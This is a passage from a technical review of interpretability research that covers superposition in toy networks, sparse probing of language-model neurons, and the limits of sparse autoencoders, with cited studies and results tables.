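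Correlated features are a bigger problem for anyone who chooses a concept in advance. If two features $a$ and $b$ always occur together and there is room for only one, the network stores their sum and drops their difference. A probe for $a$ would still beat chance, but it would measure $a + b$. In a test with three such pairs in two dimensions, the features within every pair merged when the pairs were active between about 25% and 50% of the time, and none merged when the pairs were active less than about 5% of the time.

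### From directions to neurons

The autoencoder's hidden layer has no special axes, so each feature corresponds to a direction rather than a neuron. Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer to give it neurons, and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. When features were active at least half the time, each neuron represented a single feature. When they were active at most 4% of the time, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so if each feature has its own pair, each neuron helps represent four features. These results come from the best of 1,000 training runs at each setting, and typical runs were less tidy.

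In another experiment, the network had to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. Computing one absolute value exactly takes two ReLU neurons, one for each sign. Each neuron responded to a single feature when the features were common, and to many when they were very rare. At intermediate rarity, some neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others. Such a neuron's strongest activations would nearly all come from its main feature, so an investigator who looked only at those would wrongly conclude that the neuron had a single meaning.

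### Sharing by accident

In these networks, features share neurons because there aren't enough neurons for each feature to have its own. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) describes another cause, which can operate even when there are enough neurons for every feature. The paper studies a similar autoencoder with an added penalty that favours sparse activations.

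During training, the benefit of representing a feature makes each of its weights grow in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks every weight at the same rate. Large weights therefore grow and small ones disappear. Each feature tends to end up on the neuron for which it happened to have the largest weight at the random start. Two features have the same favourite neuron with probability $1/m$. If their weights have the same sign, they interfere and one of them loses the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU removes the interference and both can stay. The expected number of shared neurons is then about

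$$\frac{d(d-1)}{2} \times \frac{1}{m} \times \frac{1}{2} \approx \frac{d^2}{4m}.$$

With 256 features, the formula predicts about 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256 neurons and still about four in a layer of 4,096. Trained networks matched it closely over this range.

Sharing did no harm in these experiments because only one feature was active at a time. If two features that share often occurred together, they would partly cancel and training would tend to separate them, so the formula may overestimate accidental sharing in a more realistic network. Retraining from a new random start should help distinguish accidental sharing from sharing caused by a shortage of space. Accidental partners should change, whereas Elhage and colleagues found that correlations between features strongly influence which ones share when space is short.

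### Computing with shared neurons

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it stores. A layer performs computation in superposition when it computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. The absolute-value network appeared to do this, but a later example led to a dispute about how to recognise computation in superposition.

Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features, with values between −1 and 1. The obvious strategy, computing 50 of these functions exactly and ignoring the other 50, gives an average squared error of 1/12, or 0.083, per active feature. The trained network had an error of about 0.06. They took this as evidence that it was computing more functions than it had neurons.

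Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. The original network carried its features along random directions that were not quite perpendicular, so each feature leaked slightly into the outputs for the others. The neurons therefore had to fit

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(f) + Mf,$$

where the matrix $M$ compensates for the leakage. A network can reduce its loss by fitting part of $Mf$, even if it computes only 50 ReLUs. Bhagat and colleagues found that the advantage over the obvious strategy grew with the size of $M$, up to a point, and vanished when they removed $M$. When they took a network trained with leakage and continued training without it, the loss jumped back to the level of the obvious strategy or above. Shi and colleagues note that these were single runs without error bars, and nobody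 has fully explained what the network does. Still, the loss advantage is no longer good evidence of computation in superposition.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then removed the leakage and changed the loss. With squared error, their network still learned only half of the 100 features. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all of them about equally well. Under squared error, one error of 1 adds as much to the loss as 100 errors of 0.1. Under the fourth power it adds 100 times as much, so spreading the error over all the features gives a lower loss. Every exponent they tried above 2 had the same effect, and the lowest of these was 2.5. Heimersheim is a co-author of all three papers.

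Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also explained how this network worked. Each feature has a codeword, a set of 5 to 7 neurons that it activates, and each neuron belongs to the codewords of 10 to 12 features. The output weights are close to a pseudoinverse of the input weights, which is a linear way of undoing the encoding. To test this account, they moved the hidden activations that one feature produced onto the neurons of another feature's codeword. They did this for every pair of features with codewords of equal length, and the second feature's output was the largest every time.

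This is much stronger evidence about location than a probe score, because moving the pattern changes the output as predicted. But the location is a set of neurons, and no single neuron in it identifies the feature. If a neuron fires for 11 equally common features, a detector that reacts whenever the neuron fires will give about ten false alarms for each true detection.

The choice of neurons hardly affects performance, provided that the codewords overlap as little as possible. A network built by hand from such artificial five-neuron codewords, with only three adjustable numbers, had a loss 1.12 times that of the trained network. The same three-number description with the trained network's own codewords had a loss 1.13 times that of the trained network, while ignoring half the features gave a loss 28 times as high as the trained network's. The computation is still approximate, and Shi and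 colleagues report that the outputs have an average slope of about 0.81, whereas an exact ReLU would have a slope of 1.

A probe can also find functions that a network never learned to compute. Hänni and colleagues (2024) proved that in suitable random one-layer networks, for any two sparse features, a linear readout can recover whether both are active, with an error that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{m}$. A probe for "French and about cooking" might therefore succeed even if the network never learned that combination.

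### New combinations of known features

In simulations without a trained network, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that linear probes did worse than sparse optimisation on new combinations of features. The activations were known features multiplied by a random matrix, so every feature had one fixed direction, exactly as in the linear representation hypothesis.

The design of the data helps to explain the probes' errors. Each probe classifies whether the first feature is stronger than 0.5. In the training data, the other active features all come from the first half of the list when the first feature is active, but can come from anywhere in it when the first feature is inactive. Activity in the second half is therefore evidence against the first feature, and a probe can lower its training error by using it. This evidence is misleading in the test data, where the first feature is always active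 and the other active features all come from the second half.

With 100 features in 47 dimensions and ten active at once, linear probes were right about 68% of the time on the new combinations. Sparse optimisation with learned directions reached 88%. But the first feature is active in every test example, so the correct answer depends on how strong that feature is. Investigators often only want to know whether a concept is present, which may be easier.

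Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are commonly used to find features that nobody has named in advance. An SAE is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned directions. Its encoder estimates the feature strengths in one pass, using weights fitted to the training data. Sparse inference at test time instead solves a new optimization problem for each activation. The algorithm they used, FISTA, starts with all strengths at zero, then repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the reconstruction error and shrinks them towards zero, for 100 or more iterations. The main argument for using it on new combinations of features is that it relies on the directions but not on which features occurred together in training.

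Each method's score was the average correlation between the true features and the recovered features matched to them. Given the true directions, FISTA scored at least 0.95 on familiar combinations at every size up to 10,000 features. In tests with up to 200 features, SAEs levelled off between 0.2 and 0.5, even when the layer was wide enough for nearly perfect recovery. More training data barely helped, and classifiers trained on the SAEs' outputs did not consistently outperform linear probes on the raw activations.

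The SAEs' learned directions caused most of the problem. Replacing an SAE's encoder with FISTA but keeping its directions left the correlation at roughly 0.15 to 0.4, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 when the algorithm learned its own directions. Top-K SAEs, which keep a fixed number of components per input, were an exception with 100 features. Their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones. With 5,000 features, they still activated about the right number of components, but only 3% of those were correct.

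Sparse inference therefore works well only when the directions it uses are accurate. With thousands of features, FISTA's own learned directions were also poor, and its accuracy on new combinations fell below that of linear probes. At 10,000 features, the linear readouts had an average correlation of only 0.07 with the true features, yet the readout for the one labelled feature still had an AUC of about 0.93 on new combinations. This is a fairly good argument for continuing to use probes when someone has a single concept and labelled examples.

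Results on language models are inconclusive. Sparse inference averaged 95.8% and linear probes 95.6% on eight text-classification datasets, using activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Top-K SAEs scored slightly lower. These tests don't withhold known combinations of concepts from training, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that does.

### What toy networks leave open

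Toy networks can show that a method fails even under favourable conditions, but success in one is weaker evidence that the method will work on a language model, partly because the experimenter decides what the toy network's features are. For real networks, Elhage and colleagues considered several definitions of a feature and mainly used "a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to", which they admit is slightly circular. Nobody can use this definition to list all of a language model's features.

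The amount of sharing also depends on how common, important and correlated the features are, and researchers don't know these quantities for language models. The training objective matters too. The toy autoencoder is trained to reproduce every feature in proportion to its importance, while a language model is trained mainly to predict the next token and may not store a concept that doesn't help with that. In Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network, raising the exponent of the loss from 2 to 2.5 changed whether features shared neurons. They leave open whether the same kind of code appears in networks with several layers.

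Elhage and colleagues point to some similarities between their toy model and larger networks. Clean and polysemantic neurons often occur in the same layer, and in the image classifier InceptionV1, polysemantic neurons become more common in later layers, where features are probably rarer. But accidental sharing can also produce a mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons, so these similarities don't show how much superposition a real network has.

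## Sparse probes on neurons and on sparse autoencoders

Investigators can use a sparse probe, which is a linear probe limited to $q$ units, to measure how few units are enough to detect a chosen concept in a real language model. If French text sets one neuron to 3 and nothing else does, a sparse probe with $q = 1$ detects French perfectly. For the concept spread over 1,600 neurons, the same kind of probe is right only 52% of the time. Comparing scores at different values of $q$ can therefore distinguish a concentrated concept from a spread-out one, even when an ordinary probe scores equally well on both.

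### Choosing the units

The hard part is deciding which $q$ units to keep. A layer of Pythia 70M, a very small language model, has 2,048 neurons, which can form about 1.4 billion sets of three. Researchers therefore usually rank the neurons and keep the top $q$. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), the founding study of sparse probing in language models, compares several ways to rank them.

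The investigator first records the activation of every neuron in a layer on labelled examples. If the concept is a property of a whole text, such as its language, the investigator averages each neuron's activation over the text's tokens. The simplest method ranks neurons by the difference between their average activation on examples with the concept and on examples without it, largest first. The investigator keeps the top $q$ neurons, trains a new classifier on those alone, and tests it on held-out data. Repeating this with smaller values of $q$ gives a curve of accuracy against $q$.

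Ranking neurons one at a time can miss useful ones. For example, a neuron that only helps to cancel noise has the same average on French and other texts, so it ranks last. A method that Gurnee and colleagues call adaptive thresholding reduces this problem. It trains a probe on many neurons, drops those with the smallest weights, retrains on the rest, and repeats. A neuron that cancels noise can have a large weight in such a probe, so the method can keep it. However, to save time, Gurnee and colleagues first remove neurons whose averages differ little, and the later steps can't restore them. For small $q$, they also use an exact algorithm that finds the best possible set among the neurons left after this first cut.

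Held-out data matters even more for a sparse probe than for an ordinary one. Suppose a layer has 8,192 neurons unrelated to the concept, and each neuron independently has a 50% chance of matching the label on each of 100 training examples. The neuron that does best on those examples will match about 69% of their labels, but only about 50% of the labels on new examples.

### Reading the curve

A high score at $q = 1$ suggests that one neuron is nearly dedicated to the concept, but it doesn't show that this neuron is the only one. If the layer has a second copy in another neuron, the curve of score against $q$ is just as flat. To find the second copy, the investigator has to remove the first neuron and run the search again.

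A score that jumps between $q = 1$ and $q = 3$ is harder to interpret, because the concept may lie along a direction that several polysemantic neurons share, or it may combine narrower features that each have their own neuron. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of "is an athlete". They found separate neurons for several sports, so a probe for athletes needs several neurons even if none of them is polysemantic. One can detect this case by checking whether only one of the neurons is active for each athlete. But that check fails for a concept like "living female soccer player", because the neurons for "living", "female" and "soccer" would all be active together, just as neurons in superposition might be.

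When a single neuron fits imperfectly, its errors can be informative. Precision is the share of a detector's positive answers that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds. The main score in the study is F1, which combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron represents something broader than the concept, or several unrelated things, while low recall with high precision suggests something narrower. For example, one neuron in the largest model responded to every passive verb in the data, but also to neighbouring prepositions. Another responded to most verbs, especially infinitives, but not to passive verbs. Neither neuron matches a category that a linguist would likely have chosen in advance.

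### Context neurons and word pairs

Gurnee and colleagues probed for more than 100 concepts in the MLP neurons of seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The concepts included languages, programming languages, parts of speech, and facts about people.

Some of the clearest results were for concepts that describe a whole stretch of text. Single neurons, mostly in middle layers, were active almost only on French, Go code, or US patent documents. Many programming languages use the word "return", but one neuron in Pythia 1B responded to it only in Go code. Deleting one of these context neurons raised the model's prediction error mainly on text from the matching context, which is evidence that the model uses the neuron as well as that the neuron represents the context.

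These neurons are nearly dedicated, but it is very difficult to prove that a neuron has only one meaning. The French neuron also responds to French names in texts in other languages, and many of the code neurons do not activate inside comments. A neuron could also respond to something so rare that no ordinary sample contains it. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but paper titles made up less than half of its activations by raw count. The rest were section titles, which were too rare among the randomly chosen negative examples to affect the score much.

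The results were different in early layers. Gurnee and colleagues took 21 pairs of words that mean something different together than apart, such as "social security" and "prime factors". For each pair, they collected 2,000 passages ending in the pair and 8,000 ending in a pair that shared only one of its words. Many individual neurons separated the two groups almost perfectly. On a much larger sample of text, however, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in Pythia 70M responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". It had scored highly at $q = 1$ because the test set contained few of its other triggers.

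For "social security", adding up the activations of three such neurons in the same layer separated the phrase almost perfectly from every other observed combination of tokens. Some other phrases activated one of the three neurons more strongly than "social security" did, but hardly any activated all three strongly. This resembles the codewords in Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's small network, where a set of neurons identified a feature although no single neuron did.

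Word pairs are especially suited to this arrangement because only one pair can end at each token, so two pairs are never active together. The only interference comes from mistaking one pair for another. Concepts such as "French" and "about cooking" can both be present in the same text, so sharing causes more interference.

Not every concept had a sparse representation. When Gurnee and colleagues probed for false statements, probes on small sets of neurons did badly, and accuracy kept improving until $q$ reached about 1,024, where it was 90% in the best layer. They suspect that this probe had found a pattern associated with unexpected words rather than with falsehood. An ordinary probe would have given the same 90% without showing that the information was so widely spread.

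### Why this does not establish superposition

Gurnee and colleagues believe "social security" is the first example of neurons in superposition found in a real language model. They also note that superposition requires more features than neurons, but they studied only 21 word pairs, and each layer of Pythia 1B has 8,192 neurons.

They instead argue that there must be more features than neurons. For instance, GPT-3 can probably recognize the names of more people than it has neurons (roughly five million). This is plausible, but it concerns what a model can respond to, and nobody has shown that each name has a separate readout.

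Polysemantic neurons could also result from a mere rotation of the features. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the activations by random matrices and trained one-unit probes on the results. The original neurons predicted the word pairs better than the random mixtures did, so the neuron axes seem meaningful. They also found that neurons in roughly the first quarter of the layers tend to have both large input weights and large negative biases, as a simple model of superposition predicts. Both results are consistent with superposition, but neither measures how many features there are.

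### Probing a learned dictionary

If a concept shares its neurons with others, an investigator might do better with a different set of units. SAEs are supposed to provide one. In its basic form, an SAE computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = b_d + \sum_{j=1}^{n} z_j u_j,$$

where $h$ is the model's activation, $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction, and each $u_j$ is a learned direction of length 1. The numbers $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are the latents. There are usually many more of them than dimensions in $h$, and training makes most of them zero on any one input by minimising the average of

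$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{n} z_j.$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises active latents. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. Among newer designs, TopK SAEs limit the number of active latents directly, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent.

Sparse probing works the same way on latents as on neurons, with $z$ in place of the neuron activations. Investigators hope the concept has its own latent, so that $q = 1$ is enough. SAE training uses no labels, so the probe tests whether the dictionary happens to contain the investigator's concept.

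*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes this as one of eight standard tests of SAE quality. The test has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, covering professions, product reviews, languages, programming languages and news topics. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measured a widely used SAE for Gemma-2-2B and found an average accuracy of about 0.72 with the best single latent and 0.85 with the best five. *SAEBench* reports that every SAE tested clearly beat a probe on the same number of raw residual-stream coordinates, which scored 0.65. That baseline is weak because single coordinates of the residual stream need not mean anything, and someone with labelled examples could train a probe on the whole vector instead.

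### SAE probes against ordinary probes

An SAE's encoder computes the latents from the activation, so the latents can't contain information about the concept that the activation lacks. They could still help if they make the concept easier to learn from few or unreliable examples. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 datasets, with tasks ranging from recognising basketball players to judging whether one sentence follows from another.

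They used activations at the last token of each text, mainly from Gemma-2-9B, and repeated the central tests on Llama-3.1-8B. Their SAE probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five methods trained on the raw activations, including ordinary logistic regression and a small neural network. Because picking the best of many SAE probes on the test data would have favoured SAEs, they picked methods by validation score, as a practitioner would. They then compared the test AUC of the method picked when SAE probes were among the options with that of the method picked when they weren't.

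| Condition | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ample, balanced data | Up to 1,024 training examples | Practitioner picks an SAE probe for 14 of 113 datasets; average AUC falls slightly |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain at any size |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain at any ratio |
| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | SAE probe worse than logistic regression on average |
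| Shifted test data | Eight datasets with translated or altered texts | SAE probe often worse than logistic regression |

Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression when labels were wrong or test data was shifted, because the validation data is also misleading in those cases.

In one of the shifted tasks, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences and then in French translations. The best latent had an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French, because it hardly responded to the phrase in other languages and did not activate on the French version. Reducing the probe from eight latents to the single most relevant one raised the French AUC by only 0.024, so irrelevant latents were not the main problem. The latent's description, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for the English examples but broader than what the latent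 detected.

The choice of baseline also matters a lot. Anthropic researchers had reported a small advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's maximum over all the tokens in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, SAE probes won 19.6% of comparisons, up from 2.2%, but the baselines still used only the last token. The share fell to 8.7% after they added a baseline that learns how much weight to give each token and used validation data to choose between the one-token and many-token versions of both methods.

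A single latent had an advantage in one case, on CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. On these disputed sentences, a latent that responds to ungrammatical text agreed with the majority more often than logistic regression did, perhaps because a classifier with only one latent is too simple to learn the labelling errors. But the latent's overall accuracy was about the same as logistic regression's, so it must have done worse on the undisputed sentences. Logistic regression could also find many of the mislabelled sentences.

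Barin-Pacela and colleagues later got consistent results on eight text datasets. But Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a dictionary of the model's true features might help only a little with probing, so weak probing results are limited evidence about whether SAEs find those features.

### Splitting

A dictionary can also spread a concept out again by splitting it into several latents that each cover part of it. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this with the first letters of words, which have unambiguous labels. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, they found one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L".

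Sparse probes can reveal this kind of split. Suppose the two kinds of token are equally common and each latent detects its own kind perfectly. A probe with $q = 1$ has precision 1 but recall 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. With $q = 2$, F1 rises to 1. Chanin and colleagues count a latent as part of a split if adding it to the probe raises F1 by more than 0.03. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes a newer design for hierarchical features, uses the same threshold.

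Splitting is more common in larger dictionaries. A latent for mathematics in a small dictionary may correspond to separate latents for algebra and geometry in a large one. The number of latents needed for a concept therefore depends on the dictionary size, which a person chooses, as well as on the model. This is not necessarily a problem, because the narrower latents are still easy to recognise, and an investigator may even prefer them.

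### Absorption

Absorption is worse because it leaves gaps that are hard to predict. In another SAE for the same model, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seems to detect tokens starting with "S" (F1 of 0.81). It activates on most such tokens but not on "short", although the model can spell that word and a linear probe classifies it correctly. A different latent, which responds to variants of "short", activates instead.

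The "short" latent supplied the missing information. Its direction overlapped with the linear probe for "S" only about a fifth as much as the main latent's did, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of the "S" direction to the reconstruction. Setting it to zero affected the model's preference for the correct first letter far more than zeroing any other latent did. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "S" component from the latent's direction, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect.

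The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular unit directions $a$ and $b$, and both features have strength 1 when present. The activation for "short" is then $a + b$. A dictionary with one latent per feature reconstructs it exactly using two latents at strength 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. If the "short" latent instead points along $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, it reconstructs the activation on its own at strength $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$.

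The "S" latent has to be off for "short", and the encoder can easily do this with $\mathrm{ReLU}((a - b) \cdot h)$, which is 1 for other words that start with "S" and 0 for "short". Since "short" always starts with "S", the combined latent is correct every time the word appears, and other words are reconstructed equally well. The dictionary with this gap in its "S" latent therefore has a lower training loss than the one an investigator would want.

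Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a small simulation with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature could occur only with a second, the first feature's latent absorbed the second's direction. The simulation had no superposition, so absorption comes from the SAE's objective and the relation between the features.

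They also found absorption in every SAE they tested on real models, including hundreds of publicly available SAEs, and no SAE's first-letter latents matched the linear probes. First-letter latents tended to have high precision but low recall in SAEs with few active latents, and the reverse in SAEs with many.

Sparse probing can easily overlook these gaps. Adding the "short" latent to a probe for "S" corrects only one word and its variants, so F1 rises by much less than 0.03 and the curve looks flat. Karvonen and colleagues therefore measure absorption directly, using an ordinary linear probe as the reference. For each token that the probe classifies correctly, they compare how much the main latents and the other latents add along the probe's direction $p$. When the main latents fall short and others make up for it, the token's score is

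$$\frac{\sum_{j \in \text{absorbing}} z_j\,(u_j \cdot p)}{\sum_{j \in \text{absorbing}} z_j\,(u_j \cdot p) + \sum_{j \in \text{main}} z_j\,(u_j \cdot p)}.$$

The score is 1 if the main latents are inactive, as with "short", and between 0 and 1 if they are active but too weak. Computing it requires a good linear probe for the concept, so an investigator who hoped to use the SAE instead of training a probe can't use the score to detect this failure.

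### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues (2024) proposed Matryoshka SAEs partly to reduce this problem. A Matryoshka SAE contains a series of nested dictionaries, each of which is trained to reconstruct the activation by itself. A small dictionary has too few latents to use one for "short", so it reconstructs activations best if its "S" latent is active on every word that starts with "S". Larger dictionaries can then add latents for specific words.

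Karvonen and colleagues compared seven SAE designs on Gemma-2-2B. With 40 to 200 latents active at a time, Matryoshka SAEs had the best results on five of the eight tests, although they reconstructed activations somewhat less accurately than the TopK designs. Their advantage over other designs was 30–40% on absorption and one other test. Absorption got worse in every design as the number of latents increased from about 4,000 to 65,000, but only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs.

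Chanin's audit of the tests makes some of these wins less convincing. Two of the five tests delete a few latents and check whether this removes one concept from a classifier without damaging others. With 500 latents deleted, SAEs scored worse on both as training went on, and Chanin recommends against using either to compare SAEs. A third test probes with the best single latent. Its score varies enough between runs on the same SAE that Chanin considers differences below 0.035 between two single runs unreliable. The version based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets was the most reliable test in the audit. Kantamneni and colleagues had compared eight designs, including Matryoshka SAEs, on those datasets and found that newer designs did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

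The absorption result is therefore the main reason to prefer a Matryoshka SAE for a fixed concept. Chanin did not audit the absorption test, but it measures the fault the Matryoshka design is meant to correct.

### Dictionaries with random directions

A good score for one latent also doesn't show that the SAE has learned the model's features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs while keeping some parts at or near their random starting values. In one version, they fixed the directions $u_j$ and trained only the encoder and the offsets. In another, they let the directions move but kept each one's cosine similarity with its starting value at 0.8 or higher. In a third, they fixed the encoder's directions, so training could adjust only when each latent switches on and what it adds to the reconstruction.

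These are averages over three training runs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and about 160 active at a time:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probe accuracy, one latent | Probe accuracy, five latents | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions near their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
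| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others. Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe a sample of latents and then predict from each description when that latent would be active. Its predictions were 90% accurate for the fully trained SAE and 88% accurate for the one whose directions stayed near their random starting values.

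The size of the dictionary explains part of this, because the best of 73,728 latents will probably be related to the concept by chance. In this layer's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with any given direction, but the closest of 73,728 random directions reaches about 0.09. The version with random directions also had a trained encoder, and Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions to match the overall covariance of the model's activations, so they were not completely arbitrary. The version with a random encoder scored 0.64 with one latent, close to the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues report for raw coordinates of the same layer.

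However, the random versions do not match trained SAEs. Reconstruction is much worse with random directions, and in layer 19 the best of the random versions had one-latent scores 6% to 9.5% below those of the trained SAEs. Across all the models, layers and designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested this way, the trained SAE was significantly better at one-latent probing in 21 of 30 comparisons. Training clearly helps, but a score of 0.7 is weak evidence of a learned feature unless a random dictionary scores much lower on the same concept.

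A simulation in the same paper suggests that SAEs are most likely to miss rare concepts. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were active on 6% of inputs and others on a few in a million. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. A rare concept may therefore have no latent of its own, even in an SAE that reconstructs activations well. A linear probe avoids this problem because the investigator can collect enough examples of the rare concept to train it.

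## Studies of individual neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs largely because they thought a model's neurons were too hard to interpret. In autumn 2026, several groups argued that this was wrong. If they are right, an investigator might find a chosen concept directly among the neurons, without training an SAE first. Most of the dispute is about how many meanings each neuron has, but how easily a concept can be localised also depends on how many neurons carry it.

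### Why researchers set neurons aside

Researchers usually interpret a neuron by running a large collection of text through the model, picking out the passages on which the neuron is most active, and looking for something those passages share. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding", and trained an SAE on a small one-layer model instead. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata recalled how poor the interpretability results for neurons had been. The median neuron in Anthropic's model scored 0 out of a possible 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

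Units that look interpretable can be misleading. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied the final layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. They used the model to turn about 625,000 sentences from four collections into vectors of 768 numbers, then found the ten sentences in each collection with the highest value for a given unit. For unit 221, the top questions from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from one set of Wikipedia passages described events with specific dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

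Two annotators looked for a shared property in sets of ten sentences to check how often such patterns appear by chance. They did not know whether the sentences were top examples or randomly drawn.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Average number of sentences fitting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest values of one unit | 25 | 80% | 6.8 |
| Highest values along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 6.9 |
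| At random | 29 | 14% | 5.1 |

Random directions looked as meaningful as the units. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to BERT giving similar sentences similar vectors, so that the ten sentences furthest out in any direction tend to resemble one another. The four collections also occupy different regions, so the furthest sentences differ in topic from one collection to another. A unit had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four collections.

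Some directions had a consistent meaning within one collection. In 27% of word-unit pairs in the novels, the word became steadily more or less common as the unit's value rose. Only 7.4% of pairs showed such a trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages.

This experiment is strong evidence against judging a unit by its top examples from one collection. It is much weaker evidence about neurons, because its units are coordinates of the residual stream, and there was little reason to expect those to beat random directions. MLP neurons did beat random mixtures in Gurnee and colleagues' test on word pairs.

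### Reading a neuron by what it adds

In the models at the centre of the 2026 dispute, a neuron is slightly more complicated than in the basic MLP. It multiplies two readings of the residual stream:

$$a_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot h)\,(u_i \cdot h), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i a_i v_i,$$

where $\mathrm{SiLU}(x) = x/(1+e^{-x})$. The first reading acts as a gate. When it is strongly negative, SiLU is close to zero and the neuron is nearly off. When it is positive, the second reading can still have either sign, so the activation $a_i$ can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Researchers call these the neuron's two poles, and often interpret them separately. Whatever turned the neuron on, it can only add a multiple of the fixed vector $v_i$ to the residual stream.

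A neuron can respond to unrelated texts for the same reason. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", which is the author's name and part of the tool's name, John the Ripper. An automatically generated description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention John.

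Shone and Dunlap, who are both at Anthropic, read the output vectors with a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes how a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ changes the residual stream at the end of the model. As *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) explains, the lens averages this matrix over many prompts and token positions, then multiplies it by the matrix $U$ that converts the final vector into a score for each token:

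$$\text{token scores for } v_i = U\,\bar{J}_\ell\, v_i.$$

The neuron makes the model more likely to write the tokens with the highest scores. The scores for the negative pole have the opposite signs.

In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some token positions contribute very noisy gradients, which corrupt the lens's average. The lens also describes every vector in terms of tokens, so it probably suits a neuron that promotes a word better than one that supplies an intermediate result.

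Three months earlier, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) had still described neurons as polysemantic, each contributing to several features depending on the context. The two views are closer than they sound, because the "John" neuron also contributes to at least two facts, although it makes the same contribution to both.

This neuron's output is clearly "John", but a probe for a fixed concept has to infer what the text is about from the neuron's activation. The neuron is active for both the Gospel and the password cracker, so a one-neuron probe for "about the Bible" would wrongly flag text about the password cracker.

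### What counts as one job

Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, makes the broadest claim. Based on preliminary audits of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

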